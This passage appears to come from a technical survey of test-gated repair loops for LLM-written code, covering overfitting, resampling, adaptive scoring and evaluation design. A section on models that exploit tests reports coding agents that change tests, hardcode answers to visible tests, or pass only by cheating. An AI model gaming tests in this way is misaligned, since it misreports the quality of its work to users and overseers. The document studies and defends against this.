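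Patches did much worse when the researchers swapped the suites, using the generated tests for repair and the instructor's tests for scoring. The generated tests had correct expected outputs, so wrong tests can't explain this. Their inputs covered the code of the correct solution but missed important behaviour, as in the median example. The students' own fixes overfitted to a similar degree. Le, Thung and colleagues later found overfitting in repair systems that derive edits from logical constraints instead of searching for them.

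### Drawing programs until one passes

Language models propose far better edits than GenProg did, but weak tests still limit how well selection works. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied the simplest kind of selection, where a model writes new programs until one passes. They sampled at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, a similar set of short Python tasks. They kept the programs that passed the original tests, then scored them on the much larger test suites of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

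The weaker a model was, the more of its passing programs failed the larger test suites. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A wrong program also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. For several models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so those models could not match GPT-4o's accuracy by trying again, however much computing time they had.

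A short calculation explains why. Let *c* be the share of candidate programs that are correct, *s* the share of correct ones that pass the suite, and *w* the share of incorrect ones that pass. Then

share of accepted programs that are correct = *c* × *s* / (*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *w*)

Suppose 20% of candidates are correct and all of these pass the tests, while 10% of the incorrect ones pass too. Out of 100 candidates, 20 correct and 8 incorrect ones pass, so an accepted program has a 20 in 28 chance of being correct, or about 71%. Drawing more candidates doesn't change this percentage.

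| Draws allowed | Some program passes | A correct program accepted | An incorrect program accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% | 8% |
| 5 | 81% | 58% | 23% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% | 28% |
| No limit | 100% | 71% | 29% |

More draws produce more correct programs, up to the ceiling of 71%, but also more incorrect programs that pass the suite. A better model (higher *c*) or a stronger suite (lower *w*) would raise the ceiling. Wrong tests lower it because they reject correct programs. If 40% of correct programs failed the suite, *s* would be 0.6 and the ceiling would drop to 60%.

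### Why the best number of attempts is small

If a false pass carries no penalty, more attempts never hurt. Stroebl and colleagues therefore assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, 0 to each task without a passing program, and a penalty between 0 and 8 to each false pass. The best number of attempts was often below ten. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in their main comparison. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to use the model at all.

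Even when attempts are independent, the first few can be worth making and later ones not, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 50% of candidates correct, and half are hard, with 2% correct. Suppose also that 10% of incorrect candidates pass the tests in both groups. An accepted program is then correct 91% of the time on an easy task but only 17% of the time on a hard one. After three attempts, the model has found a passing program for 91% of the easy tasks and 31% of the hard ones. Further attempts mostly add false passes on hard tasks. If a false pass does as much harm as a correct program does good, three attempts give the best result.

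In the experiment, false passes rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore make more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found no obvious reason for the difference.

In a repair loop, too, the programs that pass early are mostly from easy tasks, so a late pass is weaker evidence of correctness than an early one. The loop could record the round in which each program passed and send those that passed late to a person for review.

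### Generated tests on real projects

Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests and left open what would happen with generated ones. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examines generated tests on 449 bug reports from open-source Python projects. One existing system wrote a patch for each report, and another wrote a test from the report and the unpatched code. If the patch failed the test, a repair loop ran for up to 15 rounds.

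The loop stopped once the test failed on the old code and passed on the new code. Until then, it kept a revision only if the revision raised a score made of three equal parts: whether the test failed on the old code, whether it passed on the new code, and how many of the changed lines it ran. The researchers then ran the benchmark's hidden tests.

| Model | Wrong patches among those that passed at first | Wrong patches among those the loop got to pass | Both together |
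|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 14 of 22 (63.6%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 13 of 22 (59.1%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

So most patches that passed only after feedback were wrong. Claude's loop seemed to produce eight correct patches, but one of these had already been correct, and the loop broke two other correct patches, so the net gain was five out of 220 attempts. Both models are old, and newer ones should do better. Ahmed and colleagues didn't separate failures caused by weak tests from those caused by wrong tests, so some of the failures may come from wrong tests.

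An edit can fit a test too closely. In one case, Django, a framework for building websites, displayed stored data in Python's notation instead of JSON, a standard data format. The generated test checked one ordinary value. The loop's patch converted the data to JSON and showed an empty placeholder whenever the conversion failed. It passed that test but failed the hidden tests, which included a value that JSON can't represent and that Django should have displayed as plain text.

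Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the test from the model and revealing only whether it passed, which is close to the previous section's suggestion that only the gate have access to the expected output. This didn't help much. With the test hidden, 13 of Claude's 18 newly passing patches were wrong. When the researchers also removed other hints about the failure, 8 of 14 were wrong. Claude's correct new patches fell from eight to five in the first version and six in the second, while GPT-4o's fell from nine to five in both. Hiding the expected output may still protect correct code from wrong tests, but these results give no sign that it makes a weak test stricter.

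### How repeated tries wear down a gate

Each extra attempt is another chance for a bad edit to pass. If an edit that doesn't fix the bug has a 5% chance of passing the whole suite, the chance that at least one of ten such edits will pass is 40% (1 − 0.95^10).

A gate that accepts any rise in the pass rate can easily accept edits that don't improve the program. Suppose a program is right on 60% of all inputs and passes six of ten randomly chosen tests. An edit that is right on an unrelated 60% of inputs is no better overall, but it has a 38% chance of passing at least seven. After ten such edits, at least one will almost certainly have been accepted. Requiring a gain of two tests lowers the chance for each edit to 17%, but the chance that at least one of the ten is accepted is still 84%. With 100 tests and the same margin of 20 percentage points, the chance that any of the ten is accepted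 is below one in a thousand.

Organisers of machine learning competitions met this problem before language models wrote much code. Entrants submit predictions, receive a score on data whose answers are hidden, and adjust their next submission to the score. After many rounds, the best score on the leaderboard can exaggerate how good the winning method is. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a simple rule for reporting scores:

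1. Remember the best score so far.
2. If a new submission beats it by more than a set margin, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

An entrant then learns nothing from small fluctuations. With a margin of 0.1, the published score can rise only about ten times, so there are relatively few different histories of feedback an entrant could receive. That limits how many different submissions the feedback could lead to, and a standard probability bound can cover them all. Blum and Hardt proved that, for *k* submissions and *n* test cases, the leaderboard's error is at most on the order of

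(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

The error therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Under the method that the competition site Kaggle used at the time, it could grow with the square root of that number. The paper also gives a version that sets the margin automatically, based on whether an improvement is statistically significant.

With ten submissions, a margin of 0.1 and another 0.1 of permitted error, the paper's guarantee requires several thousand test cases to hold with 95% confidence, which is more than any repair loop generates for one function.

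A gate can manage with fewer if it reveals less. Suppose it keeps some tests back, answers only yes or no, and stops at the first yes. Until then, the model has only ever heard "no", so the held-back tests can't have steered its edits. The ordinary bound for programs chosen in advance then applies:

chance that any measured pass rate is off by more than *ε* ≤ 2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

For ten edits and an error of 0.1, about 300 tests are enough for 95% confidence. This adaptation isn't in Blum and Hardt's paper, and it assumes valid tests with randomly chosen inputs. Three generated tests are far too few, but the comparison shows how much a gate benefits from revealing less about its tests.

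Running several loops at once uses up the tests faster. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) covers the case of one entrant with many accounts, and the amount of data its guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten parallel repair runs that share a suite, each with its own best score, are much like one entrant with ten accounts.

### Models trained on test results

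Tests also shape a model's behaviour during training. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a model attempts many coding tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did when the tests passed. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects debugging. They trained Qwen models on programs with a single faulty line and rewarded them only for passing the tests. They then asked the models to fix new faulty programs and 1,512 programs that were already correct.

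Their own method, PreciseCoder, adds a reward for changing only the code that needs to change. It replaces each block of a known correct repair with the matching block from the model's edit, one at a time, and runs the tests. The model's block gets credit if it fixes its share of the bug, but less if it changes lines unnecessarily.

| Model and training | Faulty programs repaired | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
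|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, before training | 36.5% | 15.3 | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, test results only | 55.1% | 13.8 | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, PreciseCoder | 55.3% | 3.0 | 48.0% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, before training | 72.9% | 7.4 | 31.1% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, test results only | 76.3% | 7.9 | 26.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, PreciseCoder | 79.3% | 2.6 | 45.8% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1% | 4.1 | 48.0% | 9.3% |

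Training on test results made the models better at repairing code but also more likely to mistake correct code for buggy code. After this training, the small model changed four out of five correct programs. Zhan and colleagues also conclude that such training makes models edit more, but the evidence is mixed. The small model's edits grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines on the training tasks, but on new tasks they were slightly shorter than before training.

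The models also broke fewer correct programs after training, even though they edited more of them, probably because they had become better programmers. But the larger model did worse on whole projects after training. When the researchers applied the right fix to SWE-bench projects before the model started work, it broke 11.0% of them without the extra training and 13.1% with it. PreciseCoder lowered this to 8.9%.

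Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, changed about half of the correct programs it was asked to fix. A loop asks for a fix every time a correct program fails a wrong test, so it can't rely on the model to leave correct code unchanged.

### Models that exploit the tests

The edits described so far pass weak tests by accident, or because the model followed the feedback too closely. A model can also pass tests without attempting the task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this: changing the tests or their expected outputs, and writing code that works only for the tests the model can see.

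*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far visible tests overstate the quality of large programs. Coding agents built 30 systems from scratch, ranging from small file readers to an operating system kernel. They could run visible tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests used the same features in combination, as the specification required. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden ones. The gap was larger for weaker models, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

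The researchers call this gap reward hacking, a term for scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose. Deliberate exploits were rare, and much of the gap was ordinary failure, because combining features is harder than building them one at a time. In one database program, every feature passed its own tests, but the features couldn't share information, so the program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

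In one of the rare exploits, an agent had built a real but incomplete compiler (a program that translates code into a form the computer can run), which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A later version only stored the answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search kept it because its visible score was higher.

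One of the three search methods in the experiment always kept the version with the best visible score, much as a gate does, but this didn't close the gap. The method had the largest gap of the three with OpenAI's Codex agent, but with OpenCode, an open-source agent, it did better than the method that explored several branches. Longer searches didn't reliably help either.

Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, but they generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), where frontier models cheated often. No honest solution can pass the tests in ImpossibleBench, so any pass must be a cheat. The two results are compatible because a stronger model can do more tasks without exploiting the tests, but is also better at exploiting them when it can't do the task. A wrong test creates the same kind of task as those in ImpossibleBench, since a correct program fails it.

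*EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found that coding agents exploited tests far more often on ambiguous problems than on clear ones, though only 9 of its 154 problems were ambiguous. It found no significant trend over time. Training seems to greatly affect how often models exploit tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark on which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%.

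### Making a weak suite harder to pass by accident

Preventing the model from changing the tests takes almost no effort. The gate should run its own copy of the suite, stored where the model can't write, and ignore any changes to test files that come with an edit. UTDebug's model returns only a program, but an agent that edits files may be able to change the tests too. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately allowed this in their study, and in 3 of Claude's 22 new passes the model had changed only the test. The model also needs an alternative to failing or cheating, such as an option to report that a test contradicts the specification.

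This protection stops tampering, but it wouldn't have stopped the median patch, which fresh tests might have caught. In the ceiling example, a second suite that also lets through 10% of incorrect programs, independently of the first, would raise the share of correct programs among those accepted from 71% to 96%. But tests from one generator tend to miss the same flaws. If half of the false passes have a flaw that this generator never tests for, the second suite raises the share only to 82%, and further suites can't raise it above 83%. Tests from a different model, or based on a person's list of cases to cover, would add more than another batch from the same prompt.

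Holding back part of the suite gives some of the same benefit without extra tests. The model sees failures from one part, and the gate also requires its edits to pass the hidden part. Once the loop reveals a held-back test to the model, that test counts as visible and needs a replacement. SpecBench suggests holding back tests that combine several features, since these exposed faults that single-feature tests missed. Moving such tests into the visible suite cut the gap for a database from 35 points to 9, but widened it for the compiler by 25 points.

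Requiring an edit to pass at least two more tests than before makes sense only for large suites. With three tests, a program that already passes two can gain only one more, so the rule would block its repair. With 50 or 100 tests, requiring a gain of several would reject many edits that gained by luck, but it would also reject small, real repairs. A loop could accept those repairs if the edit breaks nothing and a fresh test confirms the gain.

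The evidence for preferring smaller edits is weaker. GenProg can remove unneeded changes from its patches, but Smith and colleagues found that this didn't reduce overfitting. The deletions that Qi and colleagues examined were about as small as an edit can be, and nearly all were wrong. Zhan and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.13 to 0.14) between smaller edits and passing the tests. Small edits are easier for a person to review, which is a good reason to choose the smaller of two edits with the same score, but small size shouldn't count as evidence that an edit is correct.

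A second model can review the accepted edit for signs that it was written just to pass the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues report that EvilGenie found model reviewers better at catching exploits than held-out tests. But they also cite 517 recorded coding sessions in which GPT-5.2 detected only 63% of the exploits, so a review that finds no exploits can't replace stronger tests.

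## Measuring whether the gate improves correctness

The gate accepts an edit only if it raises the pass rate on the generated tests, so every accepted edit raises that rate by definition. The increase is therefore not evidence that the programs became more correct. Measuring correctness requires tests that were not used in the loop, and a comparison with results for the same programs without the gate.

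### What a fair test needs

The hidden tests should only score the final programs. If their results also determine which programs to repair, which edits to keep or when to stop, the loop is using information that a real user wouldn't have.

The starting programs should include correct ones. The simplest way to get a realistic mix is to take a model's first attempts at a set of tasks and keep all of them. Each program then goes through four treatments:

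1. No repair, so the first program is also the final one.
2. Ungated repair, with the same model, prompts, test generator and number of rounds as the gated loop.
3. Gated repair.
4. Fresh sampling, where the model spends the same budget on new programs and uses generated tests to choose one.

The compute budget has to include writing tests. A three-round UTDebug run that writes a new suite each round takes at least 84 model calls. With the same number of calls, a model could write one suite (27 calls) and 57 programs from scratch, though tokens measure compute better than calls do. A gate that rejects edits at random would be a useful fifth treatment. Random rejection protects some correct programs from harmful edits, so the test-based gate should do better than a random gate that rejects the same share of edits.

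The results should count repaired and damaged programs separately. Here is a made-up example with 1,000 starting programs, of which 800 are correct:

| Treatment | Correct programs damaged | Faulty programs repaired | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 of 800 | 0 of 200 | 800 |
| Ungated repair | 60 of 800 | 50 of 200 | 790 |
| Gated repair | 15 of 800 | 40 of 200 | 825 |
| Fresh sampling | 25 of 800 | 45 of 200 | 820 |

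A study that started only from the 200 faulty programs would find that the gate lowers the success rate from 25% to 20%. On the full set, however, the gated loop ends with 35 more correct programs than the ungated one. At these rates, the gate is better when more than about 47% of the starting programs are correct. Readers can work out whether it would help with their own mix of programs only if a study reports both how many faulty programs were fixed and how many correct ones were broken.

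It also helps to log every proposed edit with the gate's decision, and to run the hidden tests on all the edits after the experiment. Together, these give the share of repairs and the share of damaging edits that the gate accepted, which are *A* and *B* in the earlier calculation of how selective a gate has to be. This takes no extra model calls.

### Paired uncertainty

All the treatments start from the same programs, so the comparison should be made program by program. Let *n* be the number of programs, *b* the number that end up correct only with the gate, and *c* the number that end up correct only without it. Programs with the same result under both treatments don't affect the difference:

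difference in accuracy = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n*

If the gate made no difference, each of the *b* + *c* programs would be equally likely to be counted in *b* or in *c*. An exact test therefore calculates the probability that *b* + *c* fair coin tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed.

When a study reports only the two accuracies, without *b* and *c*, readers have to treat the results as if they came from separate sets of programs. This usually overstates the uncertainty in the difference between the accuracies, because a program that is hard for one loop tends to be hard for the other.

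### UTDebug's results

Prasad and colleagues meet the first requirement because their system, UTDebug, repairs programs using generated tests, and they score the results on hidden tests. They used three sets of faulty programs: 158 with bugs planted by people, 325 written by language models, and 170 harder ones that already passed at least half of their hidden tests. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed every hidden test after three rounds.

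| Model and feedback | Planted bugs | Model-written | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, self-critique without tests | 52.5 | 23.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random tests | 79.7 | 34.8 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, prompted tests | 75.3 | 32.9 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, UTGen tests | 82.9 | 37.5 | 29.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, self-critique without tests | 79.1 | 39.1 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, random tests | 84.8 | 49.5 | 22.9 |
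| Qwen2.5 32B, prompted tests | 85.4 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, UTGen tests | 88.6 | 54.2 | 45.3 |

Tests from the trained generator gave the best result in every column, and also for the two Llama models in the study. The planted bugs were easy, since each program containing them failed all its hidden tests at the start. The 7B model with UTGen tests repaired 83% of these programs but only 29% of the hard programs.

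These rows don't isolate the gate's effect. Self-critique produces no pass rate for a gate to compare, so the other rows differ from it in both feedback and gating. The 32B model's 15-point lead with UTGen tests on the model-written programs could come from either better feedback or the gate's decisions.

Every starting program was faulty, so the success rate without repair was zero and no edit could lower it. A loop could still damage a program it had repaired in an earlier round, but the study didn't count such cases separately. The study therefore can't show whether the gate protects code that was correct from the start, which is the gate's main purpose when a wrong test triggers a repair. Chen and colleagues' study of ungated repair included correct programs, and repair damaged many of them, but that study had no gated version.

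### What the gate added to UTDebug

Prasad and colleagues measured the gate's contribution with an ablation, removing one part of UTDebug at a time. They used Qwen2.5 7B and the 325 model-written programs.

| Version of the loop | UTGen tests | Random tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full UTDebug | 37.5% | 34.8% |
| Without backtracking (no gate) | 34.4% | 32.6% |
| Without voting on expected outputs | 26.2% | 30.8% |

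With UTGen tests, the gate's gain of 3.2 points is about ten programs out of 325. The count is approximate because the paper's figure of 34.38% doesn't correspond to a whole number of programs. If the two results came from separate sets of programs, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.8 points, which is larger than the gain.

A paired analysis might be more favourable, but the paper doesn't give the counts it would need. The table shows how much the result would depend on those counts. Each row has a net gain of ten programs, and the last column gives the chance of a split at least that uneven if the gate had no effect.

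| Correct only with the gate | Correct only without it | Chance if the gate had no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 5 | 4% |
| 20 | 10 | 10% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |

The first row would be strong evidence and the last would be very weak. The model's answers were sampled with some randomness, so even two runs of the same loop would disagree on some programs, and a ten-to-zero split seems unlikely. The gate also gained seven programs with random tests, which is mildly encouraging but isn't an independent replication, because the starting programs were the same.

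A rough formula gives the number of programs a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level:

programs needed ≈ 8 × (share of programs on which the two loops disagree) / (difference in accuracy)²

Detecting a gain of three points takes about 530 programs if the loops disagree on 6% of them, and about 1,330 if they disagree on 15%. Running each loop several times per program would also reduce the noise.

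Voting had a much clearer effect than the gate. Without voting, the loop with UTGen tests repaired 37 fewer programs, a difference of about three unpaired standard errors. The ungated loop with voting (34.4%) also did better than the gated loop without voting (26.2%). These results support Prasad and colleagues' claim that voting is crucial, but not their claim that the gate is. In this experiment, a user with limited resources would have gained more from improving the expected outputs than from adding a gate.

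### When random tests did worse than no tests

One result contradicts Prasad and colleagues' conclusion that debugging without test feedback is the least effective method across model families. On the hard programs, Qwen2.5 32B repaired 32.9% with self-critique, which uses no test feedback, and only 22.9% in the gated loop with random tests. This is unlikely to be a typing error, because the differences the paper's text gives between UTGen and each of these methods match these figures.

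The gap is 17 programs out of 170, or about two unpaired standard errors. It is one of a dozen comparisons between random tests and self-critique, so chance may explain part of it. For the other models, random tests beat self-critique on the hard set by only 0.6 to 5.3 points.

The loop may have stopped too early, because UTDebug returns a program as soon as it passes every test in the suite, and random tests from the 32B model exposed a bug in the hard programs only 25.3% of the time. If the suite's three tests are independent and their expected outputs are right, all three miss the bug about 42% of the time (0.747³), and the loop returns the faulty program without trying to repair it. Prompted tests exposed the bug 52.0% of the time, so by the same calculation all three miss it about 11% of the time.

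That difference could account for most of the gap between the two kinds of tests. The loop repaired 40.6% of the hard programs with prompted tests and 22.9% with random tests. If random tests had been just as helpful whenever the loop didn't stop immediately, it would have repaired about 27% with them, which is close to the actual figure.

Wrong expected outputs complicate this explanation. When an input misses the bug, a wrong expected output makes the program fail anyway, so the loop continues with a misleading example. Before voting, fewer than half of the random tests had the correct expected output. The published rates imply that when a faulty program failed a random test, the test's expected output was correct about 18% to 23% of the time, compared with 36% to 50% for prompted tests. Voting must have changed these figures, but the paper doesn't report by how much.

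Results with larger suites also suggest that early stopping isn't the whole explanation. With the 7B model, UTGen kept a lead of about ten points on the hard set even when each suite had 15 tests. If random tests were independent, 15 of them would all miss a bug only about 1% of the time. Either the random tests kept missing the same bugs, or they had some other problem. The simplest check on early stopping would be to count the runs that ended in the first round without an edit.

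In this experiment, the prompt for writing tests described the program as incorrect, so if it passed every test in the first round, the tests were too weak. The loop should have written more tests instead of returning the program. Outside an experiment, a user doesn't know whether the program is faulty and could easily mistake such an early stop for success.

### One suite for guiding and scoring

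TraceCoder's ablation shows a larger effect from its version of the gate, which sometimes returns to the best program so far. Huang and colleagues ran the ablation with Gemini 2.5 Flash on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks.

| Version of TraceCoder | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 89.0% |
| Without the record of failed attempts | 86.8% |
| Without rollback | 84.6% |
| Without either | 84.4% |
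| Without any repair | 53.8% |

Removing rollback lowered the score by 4.5 points, or about 51 tasks, which is more than three unpaired standard errors. When the record of failed attempts was also missing, removing rollback lowered the score by only 2.3 points, so the two parts seem to work better together. The record may be more useful when the next attempt starts from a good program.

Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a more basic problem is that the same benchmark tests guided the loop and scored the final program. Their results were used to show the model what had failed, to trigger a return to an earlier version, and to end the loop. The 89.0% is the share of tasks on which the loop passed the tests it was working with, so the ablation measures a gain in the proxy pass rate.

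Rollback doesn't produce this gain automatically. The loop stops as soon as a program passes every test, so it would keep any complete solution it found with or without rollback. Rollback can raise the score only by giving later attempts a better starting point. That improves the search, but some of the extra programs it found could fit these particular tests and fail on other inputs.

The published scores don't show how many of TraceCoder's 51 extra passes were correct. In the SWE-bench study of test overfitting, 14 of the 22 patches that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's loop got to pass were wrong. At that rate, about 19 of TraceCoder's extra passes would be correct, a gain of 1.6 points. That estimate is probably too low, because BigCodeBench's tests come with the benchmark while the SWE-bench study's tests were generated, but it shows how much the measured gain could depend on which tests are used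 for scoring.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that inadequate tests may lead to overfitting and leave hidden flaws in place, and that "passing all tests does not guarantee true program correctness".

Using the same tests for repair and scoring also affects the comparison with fresh sampling, in which TraceCoder did much better on tasks that involve writing a whole class. The repair loop uses feedback on which tests failed and what output was expected, while a fresh program is written from the task description alone. The loop therefore has more chances to fit the scoring tests, and equal token budgets don't correct for that.

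On HumanEval, researchers could easily use the original tests to guide the loop and the additional tests from HumanEval+ to score its output. On benchmarks with a single suite, they could hold back half of each task's tests for scoring. If rollback still gained several points on the held-back tests, the case for rollback would be much stronger.

### Who decides which programs need repair

Using the hidden scoring tests to choose which programs to repair can also make a loop look better than it is. Chen and colleagues say this happened in Reflexion, an influential early system. They write that it uses generated tests as feedback but starts a repair only when a program fails the hidden tests.

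Using hidden tests to send only incorrect programs to the repair loop would be a serious flaw in an evaluation. Suppose 80% of the first programs are correct. If only the other 20% go to the loop, the score cannot fall, even if the loop would break every correct program it was given. A real user has no hidden tests to keep correct programs out of the loop.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure with no gate. The model writes its own suite of up to six tests. When a program fails that suite, the model writes a short explanation of what went wrong and uses it in the next attempt. Each new program replaces the last until one passes the suite or the attempts run out. Shinn and colleagues also criticise some earlier systems for relying on the benchmark's own tests, which they say makes those systems ineligible for a standard single-attempt score.

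Reflexion's results are also hard to reconcile with the criticism that hidden tests decided which programs to revise. With GPT-4, accuracy rose from 80.1% to 91.0% on HumanEval but fell from 80.1% to 77.1% on MBPP. If hidden tests had kept correct programs out of the loop, accuracy couldn't have fallen below that of the first programs. The drop could still have occurred if the two MBPP scores came from separate batches of first programs, and the released code may not follow the paper exactly. But the published description doesn't support the criticism.

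Shinn and colleagues attribute Reflexion's drop in accuracy on MBPP to false passes, which are wrong programs that pass their generated tests. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. This explains why Reflexion repaired less on MBPP, but not why accuracy fell. When a wrong program passes in the first round, the loop leaves it unchanged, which can't lower accuracy. If the comparison used the same first programs, the loop must have broken more correct programs than it repaired.

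False alarms could have caused that damage. On MBPP, 59% of the programs that failed their generated suite were correct, compared with 40% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues regard false alarms as the less harmful error, because the model may identify the test as wrong and leave the code alone. When it doesn't, an ungated loop has nothing to stop it from breaking a correct program.

A small ablation on 50 difficult Rust tasks points the same way. The model's first programs were correct on 60% of the tasks. Accuracy fell to 52% when the model reflected on its code and revised it without running tests, and rose to 68% when it used both tests and reflection. Shinn and colleagues attribute the fall to harmful edits, because without tests the model had no signal to stop. But each change amounts to only four programs, which is less than one unpaired standard error.

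### Ablations with newer models

No ablation from 2026 appears to isolate the gate's effect on ordinary code with a leading model and hidden tests. Several studies from that year come close, each covering part of that experiment.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) tests DRAGO, a method for repairing formal specifications, which are problem descriptions that a model has translated into logic or constraints for a solver. Unlike UTDebug's comparison with self-critique, the experiment separates the feedback that guides a rewrite from the rule for accepting it. One version uses DRAGO's feedback and keeps every rewrite, while another applies the acceptance rule without that feedback. A resampling control draws three fresh translations and chooses among them by a rule that is fixed in advance and does not use the reference answer.

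There was no formal language in which the acceptance rule alone matched the full method with both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. The same may hold for code, since a gate can only choose among the edits a model proposes in response to feedback. But a solver's diagnosis of a specification is quite different from a generated test, so the result doesn't transfer directly.

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) provides the strongest evidence from a loop that edits code. In its system, SecGent, a model writes one functional test and one security test before any code exists, and both stay the same throughout the run. Each test can contain several checks. The gate keeps a repair only if it improves one test's score without lowering the other's. It should therefore reject a patch that closes a security hole by refusing valid input, as long as the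 functional test includes such an input.

The final scores come from CWEval, a benchmark whose functional and security tests aren't used during repair. Across four open models and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gated repair raised the share of programs that passed both kinds of tests by up to 6.7% over generation without feedback. Sonnet reached 92.1% with the full system. Because the baseline includes no repair, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain an ungated loop would also have made. To measure the gate's selectivity, we would also need CWEval results for every proposed repair, including the rejected ones.

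*CausalRepair* (2026) shows why correct repairs should be counted separately from those that only pass the tests. Its system produced 313 correct repairs with its repair loop and 255 when it had to write each patch in one attempt. This is good evidence that a loop with test feedback can improve correctness, but like the SecGent comparison, it measures the effect of the whole loop, not of the rule for keeping edits.

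### Testing the gate separately from the repairs

Another approach is to give different gates the same set of repairs. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, did this for programs that had to keep working after an update to Python, Node.js or SQLite. Each gate either released or blocked a repair, with no further rounds. Hidden requirements determined which repairs were correct. The researchers fixed their main hypotheses and analysis before asking any model for a repair, which makes it harder to pick a favourable result afterwards.

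In the main experiment, each repair combined code fragments from a fixed set. The researchers could therefore run every possible repair and calculate exactly what each gate would release, without depending on which repairs a model proposed.

A gate that used only typical inputs accepted 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input that a researcher wrote from the release notes cut this to 6.5%, while the gate still blocked only about 1% of the correct repairs. The ratio *A* / *B* from the earlier calculation, here the acceptance rate for correct repairs divided by the rate for wrong ones, rose from about 2.4 to 15. The comparison is loose because *B* was defined for edits that damage a correct program, and these were failed attempts to repair a broken one. But it shows how much one well-chosen input can improve a gate without changing its rule.

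These gates had an advantage over most generated suites because no model had to predict the expected outputs for the added inputs. The old program, running on the old version of the software, supplied them. The results therefore show how well a gate can work when the main problem is choosing inputs.

Three inputs written by GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that had the release notes but not the repairs, also cut the share of wrong repairs released, to 7.0%. When models wrote tests to check their own repairs, wrong releases fell for every model family, but no difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

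The result also depends on which wrong repairs are used to test the gate. When Chen, Zhu and colleagues added wrong programs that matched the old output on typical inputs, the gate with the unusual input accepted 16.8% of them. Models rarely chose these programs, so the average over all possible repairs can differ from what a user would see.

In another experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing fragments. The table shows the share of wrong programs released, among those that ran without errors on the typical input.

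| Model that wrote the repair | Typical inputs only | With one unusual input |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3.6 | 65.3% | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 71.3% | 48.1% |

The gate released nearly half of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong programs even with the unusual input, though the model wrote so few that its figures are less certain. A better model may fix the obvious mistakes and leave only the ones that tests tend to miss. Error rates measured with one model may therefore be too low for a stronger one, and a team that changes models should measure them again.

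## Preventing regressions over a series of changes

The loops described so far repair one program and then stop, but most software keeps changing. A user asks for one feature, then another, and each edit can break something an earlier one added or fixed. Tests for the earlier requests already exist by then, so a gate can rerun them and compare the results before and after the new edit.

Rejecting an edit does more harm in a series of changes than in a repair loop, because the old version lacks what the user just asked for. A gate that only protected earlier behaviour could succeed by rejecting every edit. The gate therefore has to check that the code fulfils the new request and still fulfils the earlier ones.

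### Eight requests in a row

*Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) converts 542 short Python tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ into eight-turn conversations. In the first turn, the model writes a function. The next seven turns are requests to reject invalid inputs, accept numbers written as text, cache results, add a feature, turn the function into a class, log calls, and speed up the algorithm. Each request also includes an instruction to preserve what the earlier turns established.

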